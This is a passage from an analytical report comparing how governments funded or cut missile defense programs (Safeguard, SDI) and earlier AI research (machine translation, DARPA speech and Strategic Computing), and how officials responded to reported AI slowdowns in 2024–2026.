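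Secrecy explains the Safeguard delay better than it explains SDI. President Nixon did not learn of Bell Labs' doubts until eight months after the Senate had split evenly on whether to stop the system. Spinardi writes that Congress ended Safeguard quickly once it emerged that the Pentagon had little faith in the system and planned to shut it down. If senators had known in 1970 what Nixon knew, the program might well have ended sooner.

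The main criticisms of SDI were public by 1987, but Congress kept funding it. Cirincione says that scores of independent studies were available to "anyone who cared to read them." Some of the secrecy is also reasonable, since publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help an attacker.

### Contractors and districts

Cirincione calls the drive to win and keep contracts "the major factor" behind programs like SDI, and dismisses the strategic arguments as a veneer. He cites the defense industry's 775 lobbyists and the more than $415 billion that Congress has authorized for missile defense since 1983. These figures are evidence that companies had a strong motive to lobby, but not that lobbying changed the outcome.

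Campaign donations are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* reported that 19 political action committees set up by contractors had given $6 million to congressional supporters of SDI. The figure came from the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group that often criticized Pentagon spending. The contractors may have bought votes, or they may have given money to members who already agreed with them.

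Voting records offer a better test. If contracts drive votes, members who otherwise oppose a weapon should support it when their own districts get the money. Adams cites James Lindsay's 1991 book *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, which found that among doves in Congress whose districts had a major SDI contractor, 34 voted against funding the program and only 6 voted for it.

So 85 percent of these members voted against a local employer's interest. This is strong evidence that contracts don't decide most votes, but they could still have a smaller effect. For example, if 95 percent of the doves without a local contractor voted against SDI, local contracts might have changed about 4 of the 40 votes.

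Most studies of defense votes agree with Lindsay that ideology predicts votes better than local benefits do. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues (2008)* disputes this, arguing that researchers had counted only the benefits of supplying the military and had ignored voters' wider economic interests in foreign policy. Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, examined five House votes on space policy and found that local economic benefits can play an important role. Ideology may divide members less on space policy than on nuclear weapons, which would leave more room for local interests.

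Even a small effect can matter in a close vote. On September 22, 1987, the Senate tied on an amendment to limit SDI to $3.7 billion for fiscal 1988, and Vice President George H. W. Bush cast the deciding vote against it, according to Voteview (1987). A single senator worried about a local contractor could have decided the result. Not much money depended on the vote, though, since Congress eventually provided $3.9 billion.

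The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* described a study that also found SDI would send a disproportionate share of federal research funds to a handful of states. Members of Congress from those states had a strong reason to support the program, but the rest had little to lose by cutting it. When Richard Cheney was defense secretary, Time reported that House members had refused to end the F-15 fighter, the M-1 tank and the V-22 transport plane to keep production lines in their districts open. But the House cut SDI to almost $2 billion below the administration's request. Local jobs probably protect weapons in production better than they protect research.

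The armed services were another interest group, and they did not all want SDI to grow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had welcomed Reagan's speech, but they later worried that deploying a defense would take money from their other programs. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, tried to make SDI follow the Pentagon's standard procurement procedures.

Studies of final votes may miss some of the contractors' influence. By the time members vote, officials have already chosen which programs to propose and committees have written the bill. A company that helped shape the proposal would not need to change anyone's vote.

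### Money already spent

In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton told the Senate that ending a waterway project after spending $1.1 billion on it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." The $1.1 billion was a sunk cost. Finishing the waterway could not recover it, so only future costs and benefits should have counted.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes Denton and describes experiments on this way of thinking. The researchers asked students to imagine running a company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90 percent complete when a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the money. A second group considered spending $1 million to start the same kind of plane against the same competition, and only 10 of 60 would have done it. When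 the researchers raised the cost to $10 million, the result was again 10 of 60.

Spending also seemed to affect what people believed. Students who had already paid for most of the plane gave it a 41 percent chance of financial success on average, compared with 34 percent among those who had paid nothing. If officials react the same way, sunk costs could make them misjudge the evidence as well as ignore it.

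Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real purchases, in which they randomly gave some buyers of theater season tickets a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, while those with discounts used about 3.3. The difference was no longer significant over the last five plays.

A meta-analysis of about 100 results from such experiments found a moderate effect overall. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was a little under half a standard deviation. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce the effect, so trained officials may be susceptible too.

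*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) gives the best reason to doubt that sunk costs lead people to keep investing. Participants in the experiment made an initial investment and then chose whether to put in more. The usual bias appeared in hypothetical scenarios but reversed in the actual investment task, where people who had invested more were less likely to continue. Evidence from real companies points the other way. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes research by Guenzel, who found that sunk costs did affect whether public companies sold off businesses they had acquired.

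The Pentagon has cancelled weapons programs despite large sunk costs. The Washington Post's *Why the Pentagon Spent $46B on 12 Weapon Programs it Never Finished* (2014) reports that it cancelled the Crusader artillery program after spending more than $2 billion and the Comanche helicopter after spending $8 billion. Sunk costs may still have delayed those decisions, but the totals alone don't show whether they did.

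It can also be rational to finish a program that the government should never have started. In the $30 billion example, a 1 percent chance of $2 trillion is worth $20 billion, so committing the full amount at the start loses $10 billion on average. But after the government has spent $20 billion, finishing costs only $10 billion more, and the chance is still worth $20 billion if the odds have not fallen. GAO correctly advises the Pentagon not to base cancellations on sunk costs, but following this advice would sometimes mean finishing a bad program.

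This gives sponsors a reason to spend quickly. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents began to challenge new plants.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Continued funding fits all these explanations, so it can't show which is right. Cases where one condition changes and the others stay roughly the same are more useful.

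| Reason for paying | Change to look for | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | The weapon fails a test that its sponsors had agreed would be decisive | Funding stops |
| Bargaining chip | The rival accepts the limits that the government wanted | Funding stops or falls sharply |
| Domestic politics | Voters lose interest, but the tests go well | Funding falls anyway |
| Secrecy | Results that officials already knew become public | Support in Congress falls |
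| Contractors and districts | Work moves from one district to another | Support moves with it |
| Sunk costs | Two programs have equal prospects and equal costs to finish, but one has already cost more | The more expensive one survives |

Historical cases rarely allow such clean comparisons. The 1972 treaty, for example, limited the Soviet defense, completed a bargain and restricted Safeguard all at once. Option value is the easiest explanation to check, because sponsors can write down before a test which result would make them stop. If they refuse to name one, or continue the program after getting the result they named, option value is not the reason it continues.

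## What did military funders do when earlier AI fell short?

American defense and intelligence agencies have funded AI research since the 1950s and have cut it back at least three times. They stopped funding most machine translation research in the 1960s, ended a speech recognition program in 1976, and let a much larger program, Strategic Computing, wind down in the late 1980s. All three cost far less than the missile defense programs of their time and were tiny compared with current AI spending.

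### Machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed that a computer could translate a few simple, specially chosen Russian sentences into English. One result was "TNT is produced from coal." Over the next decade, the CIA, the armed services and the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, paid for attempts to translate ordinary Russian scientific papers by computer.

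Real papers were much harder to translate. One program turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets," a literal rendering of the Russian, and another gave "earth/land/soil" and left the reader to choose. Grammar alone often can't settle what a sentence means. In "I saw a man in the park with a telescope," either person could have the telescope. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the field had reached "a semantic barrier," because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well.

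By then the agencies had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Labs. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), counted $19.8 million of government support. The Defense Department had provided $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, not counting money it had passed through the foundation. The total included computer equipment and loosely related research. Hutchins, in *ALPAC* (1996), estimates that American translation research itself received only $12 million to $13 million.

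The psychologist John Carroll, a committee member, ran an experiment comparing three human and three machine translations from the same Russian book. He asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate the clarity of sentences on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea "only after considerable study." The students then read a careful translation of each sentence and judged how much it added to what they had understood, which showed that the machine translations had also lost more of the meaning. Eighteen people who could read Russian ranked the six translations similarly.

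The committee also estimated the cost of translating 11 million Russian words, roughly a year's work for one agency. The Joint Publications Research Service, listed in the table, was a government office that hired freelance translators.

| Method | Quality | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | good | $440,000 |
| Machine translation corrected by an editor | fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | fair to good | $350,000 |
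| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | fair | $240,000 |
| Uncorrected machine translation | unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |

Correcting the machine's output used up most of the saving, since the editor had to know Russian and took about as long as a translator. Uncorrected output was cheap to produce but took twice as long to read. Compared with the Joint Publications Research Service, it saved $13.97 per 1,000 words, but it cost each reader about five extra minutes, worth 80 cents. The net saving per 1,000 words for N readers was therefore:

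$13.97 − ($0.80 × N)

Uncorrected machine translation was cheaper for up to 17 readers and more expensive for 18 or more. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, so the committee concluded that uncorrected output would waste far more money than it saved. But that conclusion assumes that someone read every copy in full. If only one recipient in ten did, the two methods would have cost about the same.

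The committee also doubted that the government needed machine translation, which, like the nuclear-powered bomber, already had a good substitute. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. The committee found no intelligence organization that wanted more money for human translation.

Supporters of machine translation thought the committee's verdict was unfair. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained that the committee had not consulted the project's members and predicted "freely usable" machine translation within four to five years, according to Nelson (1967) in Science. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used uncorrected translations for two years and were satisfied, mainly because the translations came quickly. Hutchins criticizes the committee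 for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, but agrees that the translations were poor and had not justified their cost.

### How fast the translation money went

Sponsors had begun to lose confidence before the committee reported. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its spending from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to about $600,000 in 1963. It spent $2 million in 1964, when it installed a working system at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and $680,000 in 1965. The Georgetown project, the CIA's main investment, received no money after 1963.

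The National Science Foundation responded to the report, published in November 1966, by telling researchers it would not renew their translation grants. In 1964 the foundation had supported work on translation or related subjects at nine institutions. By the fall of 1970 the whole federal government supported five translation projects, according to *Mechanical Translation* (Roberts and Zarechnak, 1974), whose coauthor A. Hood Roberts had been the committee's executive secretary. By the two-budget-year test, the foundation's program probably counts as ended. The military's spending had shrunk by more than half in the year before publication, so the report can't have caused that cut, though the committee was already at work.

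### A speech program that met its targets

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a program to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. He did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (National Academies Press). The system was originally meant to recognize 10,000 words spoken by anyone. DARPA's advisers recommended aiming for only 1,000 words on a restricted subject, with a few speakers in a quiet room. The system was to get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time.

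DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more. By 1976 Carnegie Mellon University had built Harpy, which handled spoken requests for documents. The restricted subject made the task easier, because people ask for documents in a fairly small number of ways. Harpy knew 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong about 5 percent of the time, and responded roughly ten times faster than the plan required.

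DARPA still ended the program without paying for the second phase. It had set targets in 1971 but had not fully settled how to test systems against them, and the tests of Harpy caused a dispute within DARPA and among researchers. Some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed. They had some reason to be disappointed, since Harpy's vocabulary was a tenth of what Roberts had wanted and nobody had shown that it would work outside a quiet room, but DARPA had accepted those limits at the start.

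The speech program is therefore poor evidence that military funders respond to technical failure, because they stopped funding it after mostly good results. It also shows that sponsors who set targets in advance can still dispute whether a program met them if they haven't also agreed on the test.

Public support for AI at British universities also shrank after a civilian review in 1973. The mathematician James Lighthill conducted the review for the Science Research Council, which funded university research, and concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises.

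### Strategic Computing and the fear of Japan

In 1982 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a government program to build a new kind of computer for AI. Many Americans already worried about Japan's success in trade and saw the project as a threat to their lead in high technology. In 1983 DARPA started Strategic Computing, which spent over $1 billion in ten years (Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*).

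Fear of Japan made it easier to win support for the program, but DARPA had wanted faster computers anyway. In 1981 the Defense Science Board had ranked AI second among the technologies that might transform defense in the 1990s. As with Buran, the rival's plans were not evidence that the technology would work.

Two of DARPA's leaders disagreed about how to organize the work. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to support research broadly and let military uses follow, and he thought trying to predict specific applications was largely futile. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to start from particular military products. Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, and the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper with winning support in Washington by naming specific applications.

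The applications were a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. DARPA's planners drew the program as a pyramid. Better chips and computers with many processors working in parallel formed the base. They would support work on vision, language and speech, and on expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Machine intelligence was at the top. A delay near the base could hold up everything above it. In 1984 the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and colleagues attributed the plan partly to "ordinary naivete" and "unwarranted optimism."

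The table compares the plans for the four AI technologies with Salisbury's account of the results.

| Technology | Planned use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine vision | the vehicle | progress on specific uses, but much slower and less accurate than people |
| Language understanding | battle management | moved into military and commercial use |
| Speech recognition | battle management and the pilot's assistant | moved into military and commercial use |
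| Expert systems | all three applications | some useful specialized systems, but no general-purpose one |

DARPA had expected faster computers to overcome the limits of earlier AI. The faster computers helped with speech and language, but the vision and expert systems still worked only in the settings their designers had planned for. For example, a vision system built to steer a vehicle could not guide a machine in a factory.

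### How Strategic Computing faded

Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, doubted that general-purpose AI had ever been a realistic goal and redirected the program toward systems for particular military jobs. At the end of 1985, Congress reduced the Pentagon's research budget, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. A new deficit law then required $11.7 billion in federal cuts for fiscal 1986, half of it from the Pentagon. President Reagan exempted military personnel and SDI, so the Pentagon's other programs had to absorb larger cuts.

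Later in the decade, DARPA's managers drafted but never released a plan for a second phase, which moved "machine intelligence" from its separate place in the pyramid into "software." DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing to Congress after 1988, and by 1990 the original AI goals had disappeared. A new program for high-performance computing replaced Strategic Computing. By the two-budget-year test, Strategic Computing moved to a narrower goal after Amarel's negative assessment in 1985, and the search for general-purpose AI ended about three years later.

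DARPA didn't make it easy to judge what the program had achieved. It commissioned a history of the program, published as *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but withdrew its support before they had finished. The head of its computing office feared that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the records, and they found that even veterans of the program disagreed about its goals and achievements.

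### Why these programs were easier to cut

Few people depended on the AI programs. The government supported machine translation research at only 17 institutions between 1956 and 1965. Strategic Computing was bigger, but it cost about $100 million a year, compared with more than $3 billion for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The programs' size may have mattered less in Congress than one would expect, since Lindsay's study found that local contracts changed few votes on SDI. It probably mattered more inside the Pentagon, where ending a small program disrupted fewer plans.

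No president had publicly promised that any of these programs would succeed. The 1986 cuts are the best comparison, because Strategic Computing and SDI were both ambitious research programs in the same department, and Reagan protected only the one he had announced on television. But this was a single decision, and Reagan also had diplomatic reasons to protect SDI.

DARPA's technical managers could change a program's direction without a public reversal. They also left their posts quickly. Roland and Shiman list seven DARPA directors, one of them acting, between 1983 and 1993. A new manager has less reason to defend a predecessor's promises, which may help limit the influence of sunk costs. But expert managers don't always follow expert advice. Lawrence Roberts ignored it when he started the speech program, and later managers ended that program after its best system had met the targets.

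Clear measurements mattered most in machine translation. The committee could give a machine and a person the same Russian page and compare the translations, whereas nobody can test a missile defense against a real attack. Measurement explains less about the other two programs. The speech program had the clearest targets and met most of them, while Strategic Computing lost funding under a deficit law regardless of its results.

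### The parts that survived

Several useful parts of these programs survived even though they had no powerful backers, which suggests that weak political support was not the only reason the programs ended. Pedtke (1997), an Air Force official, reported in *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* that the Air Force kept a large translation operation running from 1964 until at least 1997. SYSTRAN replaced the original IBM system, and by the mid-1970s the Air Force was sending out nearly half of a 15-million-word output without corrections, according to Toma (1976), whose company made SYSTRAN. Macdonald's prediction had therefore partly come true for readers who could tolerate bad English.

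Some of Strategic Computing's work survived. The military began using DART, a program for planning how to move troops and equipment, during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War. Work on parallel computers continued under the high-performance computing program, so in that area the government changed the program's name and purpose more than it cut the research.

The surviving tools had regular users who needed them for a specific job. A scientist who needed the gist of a Russian paper this week might prefer a poor translation now to a good one next month. The committee measured quality carefully but gave speed less weight than these readers did. Most of the evidence that the readers were satisfied comes from people who ran or sold the systems, but the Air Force's continued use of machine translation for more than 30 years is stronger evidence.

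Political weakness therefore better explains why officials could cut these programs than what they chose to cut. They mostly gave up on general-purpose systems that were still far from working and kept narrower tools that people used. That was a fairly sensible response to the evidence, with the speech program as the main exception.

Funders could also reverse this response. IBM and other companies continued to work on speech recognition after 1976, and DARPA began funding it on a large scale again in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. Funding for translation research took longer to return. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought the cuts had been timely, because researchers had largely exhausted the methods available in the 1960s, but also noted that the systems still in use were based on research nearly 20 years old. Slocum (1985) found no American government funding for the field,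 although Pedtke counted $20 million of government spending on translation research between 1978 and 1993. Even by Pedtke's count, Europe spent more than three times as much and Japan ten times as much.

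## How have governments responded to signs that AI was slowing?

Machine translation disappointed its sponsors in the 1960s, and most of them stopped paying within a few years. Twice since 2024, many observers have thought that modern AI was stalling too. In November 2024 journalists reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment. Governments kept announcing new AI plans after both episodes. But AI was also still improving as of December 2026, so officials who discounted the warnings have not been shown to be wrong.

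### The reports of November 2024

A large language model gets most of its general ability from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Developers had found that predictions improved fairly steadily as they added data and computing power, a pattern they called scaling laws. But each further gain of the same size took several times as much computing power as the last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from about $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in the following years.

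That November, Bloomberg reporters described similar trouble at three companies, in a story republished by TechCentral. After a first round of training, OpenAI's Orion model did poorly on coding questions unlike those it had trained on. Insiders thought it improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5, even though, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, it had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

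Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Sutskever had been an early champion of scaling, so his remark carried more weight than it would have from a longtime critic. But he had also just founded a company working on an alternative.

The explanations involved different kinds of limit. Developers had used up most of the easily available text, which restricts pre-training in particular. Power shortages and hardware failures had also disrupted training runs, but these were engineering problems that money might fix. Outsiders could check little of this because most of the sources were anonymous and the companies had not released the models.

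People drew opposite conclusions from the same reports. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Sparks (2024) concluded in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, written for Georgetown's law school, that the era of explosive growth might be ending. Amodei said that scaling laws were "not laws of the universe" but that he would bet on them continuing. The industry analysts Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) dismissed talk of an end to scaling as fear and doubt spread by part-time forecasters.

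The best argument against expecting a stall was that pre-training is only one way to improve a model, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations pointed out in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, a model that spends longer working on a problem before it answers. Developers call this test-time compute. The model might generate several possible solutions, evaluate them and choose the most promising. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, so the figure doesn't carry over to language models, but the result explains why researchers thought they had another way to improve them.

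### The next six months

On November 19, 2024, days after these reports, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. All 12 members approved the recommendation. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI companies and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies its top priority rating. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was current only to October 11, a month before the news stories appeared, so it does not show that the commission ignored them. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. The commission could only make recommendations, so its proposal did not yet commit any money.

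President Biden made a firmer commitment on January 14, 2025, when he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three federal sites each where companies could build data centers for frontier AI (*Executive Order 14141*, 2025). The companies would pay for construction, including new power plants, and the government aimed to have the sites operating by the end of 2027. It was offering land and faster permits more than money.

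In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI on February 11. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) set out a plan to raise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", which are very large computing centers. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the fund would finance four of them, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, to train the largest and most complex models. The plan therefore backed the approach whose returns researchers had questioned three months earlier. The €200 billion was a target for investment from many sources, not money governments had set aside.

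China also set up a national investment fund for the AI industry in January 2025, with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion.

The November reports did not stop these plans, but this does not show that governments considered the reports and rejected them. Large programs take months to prepare, so officials had probably started work on some of these before the reports appeared. The release of R1 in January also attracted much more attention than the reports. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, seemed cheap to build, and American technology stocks lost about a trillion dollars in value. A European leader planning a February speech now had another reason to worry about falling behind, whatever Orion's test scores had been.

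### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The launch went badly. OpenAI abruptly withdrew older models that people liked, the system that routed questions to different versions of the model malfunctioned, and some of the company's graphs were misleading. GPT-5 also lost to xAI's Grok 4 on some tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 9.9 percent to Grok 4's 16 percent, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*.

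New Scientist concluded that the modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". An academic writing in The Conversation (2025) thought the release might mark a shift away from ever more complicated models, perhaps toward ones people could understand and control.

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, disputed these verdicts. New Scientist's reporter had relied partly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44 percent on it and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, so GPT-5 could not have repeated that 42-point gain. On a harder test with room left to improve, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent of real programming problems and GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

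The research group METR uses a measure that doesn't have the same ceiling. It estimates how long programming tasks would take a person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete read these figures as a slight slowdown because the second increase was proportionally smaller. But the second increase also took less time. The last column shows how long the task length took to double, calculated from METR's estimates.

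| Step | Months between releases | Growth in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | about 33-fold | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | about 27-fold | 6.1 months |

Progress on this measure was slightly faster after GPT-4 than before it. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and these tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR found in one experiment that AI tools could slow programmers down while making them think they were working faster. The figures are therefore good evidence that the models had not stalled, but weaker evidence of how useful the gains were.

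The release was also a poor test of scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company could have built another giant model but was short of chips, so it built one that would be cheaper to run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, argued that critics had judged the model as though OpenAI had put far more computing power into it. OpenAI had also released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o1 and its successor o3, so the step looked small to people who had used those, though it would have looked very large to someone who had last used GPT-4.

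### What officials concluded

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, published the clearest official reaction. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning the prediction that one company's model would start improving itself, leave its competitors far behind and become superintelligent. Instead, leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another.

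Sacks did not say that AI had stalled. *David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) also refers to "strong improvement", and *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) quotes the warning that the situation could change. Similar scores are reasonable evidence that no company was far ahead, but they are weak evidence of how fast AI was improving, because all the companies could be improving quickly together.

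Others in Washington seem to have gone further. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". This is one person's impression, but it fits the press coverage.

Obsolete linked this mood to President Trump's decision, soon after Sacks's post, to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which American export controls had blocked. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training models but runs them well. If officials no longer expected AGI soon, they might worry less about who had the chips and give more weight to sales.

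The timing gives little reason to think GPT-5 caused the policy. Nvidia had announced in July, before the launch, that the government had promised to license the sales. Mowshowitz, who opposed the sales, also thought the administration had settled on its course months earlier and that GPT-5 had only given its supporters a new talking point. If so, the perceived slowdown helped justify a policy that officials already wanted. This resembles the missile gap, except that the doubtful evidence in 2025 supported the policy officials wanted, whereas the corrected evidence in 1961 was inconvenient.

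The Pentagon made a more lasting change late that year. It dissolved Replicator, a program begun in 2023 to buy thousands of cheap drones, and gave its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, the drones had persistent technical faults and worked poorly with existing command systems, and some of the systems offered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The program also lacked software to direct large groups of different drones. These problems were unrelated to language models.

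The European Commission followed its computing plans with a strategy in October 2025 to get more companies and public services to use AI. It still justified the gigafactories on industrial grounds, expecting them to improve productivity, create demand for European chips and make the EU less dependent on foreign technology. Those aims could justify some computing centers even if the largest models stopped improving, though perhaps not centers designed to train those models.

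### Chinese warnings about duplication

Outsiders cannot easily add up what the Chinese government spends on AI, because the money passes through national funds, state banks and many local governments. The American commission described a general Chinese policy of "massive subsidies to targeted industries", including AI, but its members were advocating an American program to compete with China's.

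Chinese leaders have complained about waste. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. At the end of August an official at the national planning agency said that the government would prevent disorderly competition in AI. But the government still supported the technology, and that same week it published a plan to spread AI through the economy.

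Xi spoke several weeks before GPT-5 came out, so these warnings were not a reaction to it. They also concerned duplicated spending rather than slowing progress. A province that builds a half-empty data center because its neighbor has one wastes money even if AI is improving quickly. Governments that copied each other's beam weapons in the 1980s had the same problem, but no higher authority could tell them to stop, whereas Beijing has some authority over the provinces.

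DeepSeek's choice of chips is a better example of a technical limit changing a decision. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The chips were not good enough, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training. The failure was quick and obvious, and the company it hurt could act on it, which was seldom true of missile defense.

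### What happened to capability

In December 2024, within weeks of the November reports, OpenAI announced o3, which improved by more than ten percentage points on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. The reports may well have been right about pre-training, but it was a mistake to infer that AI as a whole would slow down.

Progress since GPT-5 has been faster still. GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. In March 2026 the foundation introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which people could solve every environment but frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, though the second result is less directly comparable with the earlier scores.

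An official who cut AI programs in late 2024 or August 2025 because of the reported slowdown would therefore have made a mistake. Officials who kept going were right, but this doesn't show that they weighed the evidence well, since they would have been right even if they had never heard of it. Neither episode can show how governments would behave in a real plateau, because each set of doubts lasted only a few months, less than one budget cycle, and informed people disagreed throughout.

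### The commitments of 2026

The White House issued two broad directives on AI in June 2026. An executive order on June 2 required rapid adoption of AI and stronger cyber defenses across the government. Three days later, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 required the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their own adoption.

Neither came with much new money, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). The Pentagon buys most such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war in Iran had drained them. On June 24 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, but the request had no line for this software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military and would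 gain from a dedicated fund, as the article acknowledges, but the missing budget line is easy to verify.

In the fall, Trump's language became more ambitious. On September 29 he signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. ABC News's first report, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), mentioned no budget for the force.

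The largest sum was for DAWG. The office received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and in the spring the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation law, as most of the Golden Dome request did. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said the Pentagon chose reconciliation because it would have longer to commit the money, the increase was meant to be a one-time boost, and the technology was changing quickly.

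*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June Senate appropriators already doubted that Congress would pass such a law. The Senate and House appropriations committees put much smaller amounts in their own drafts. The table is based on the assumption that the Senate's $3 billion is in addition to the $1 billion in the regular request.

| Stage | Amount for DAWG | Multiple of 2026 funding |
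|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million | 1 |
| 2027 request, including reconciliation | $54.6 billion | about 240 |
| House draft, June 2026 | $1 billion | about 4 |
| Senate draft, November 2026 | about $4 billion | about 18 |

The committees offered between 2 and 7 percent of the request, and even the lower figure would be a fourfold increase. The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). As with Golden Dome, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the reliance on one-time money. It wanted to fund more of the drone work through the regular budget, and it divided the money among the armed services, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

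### Drones or AI research?

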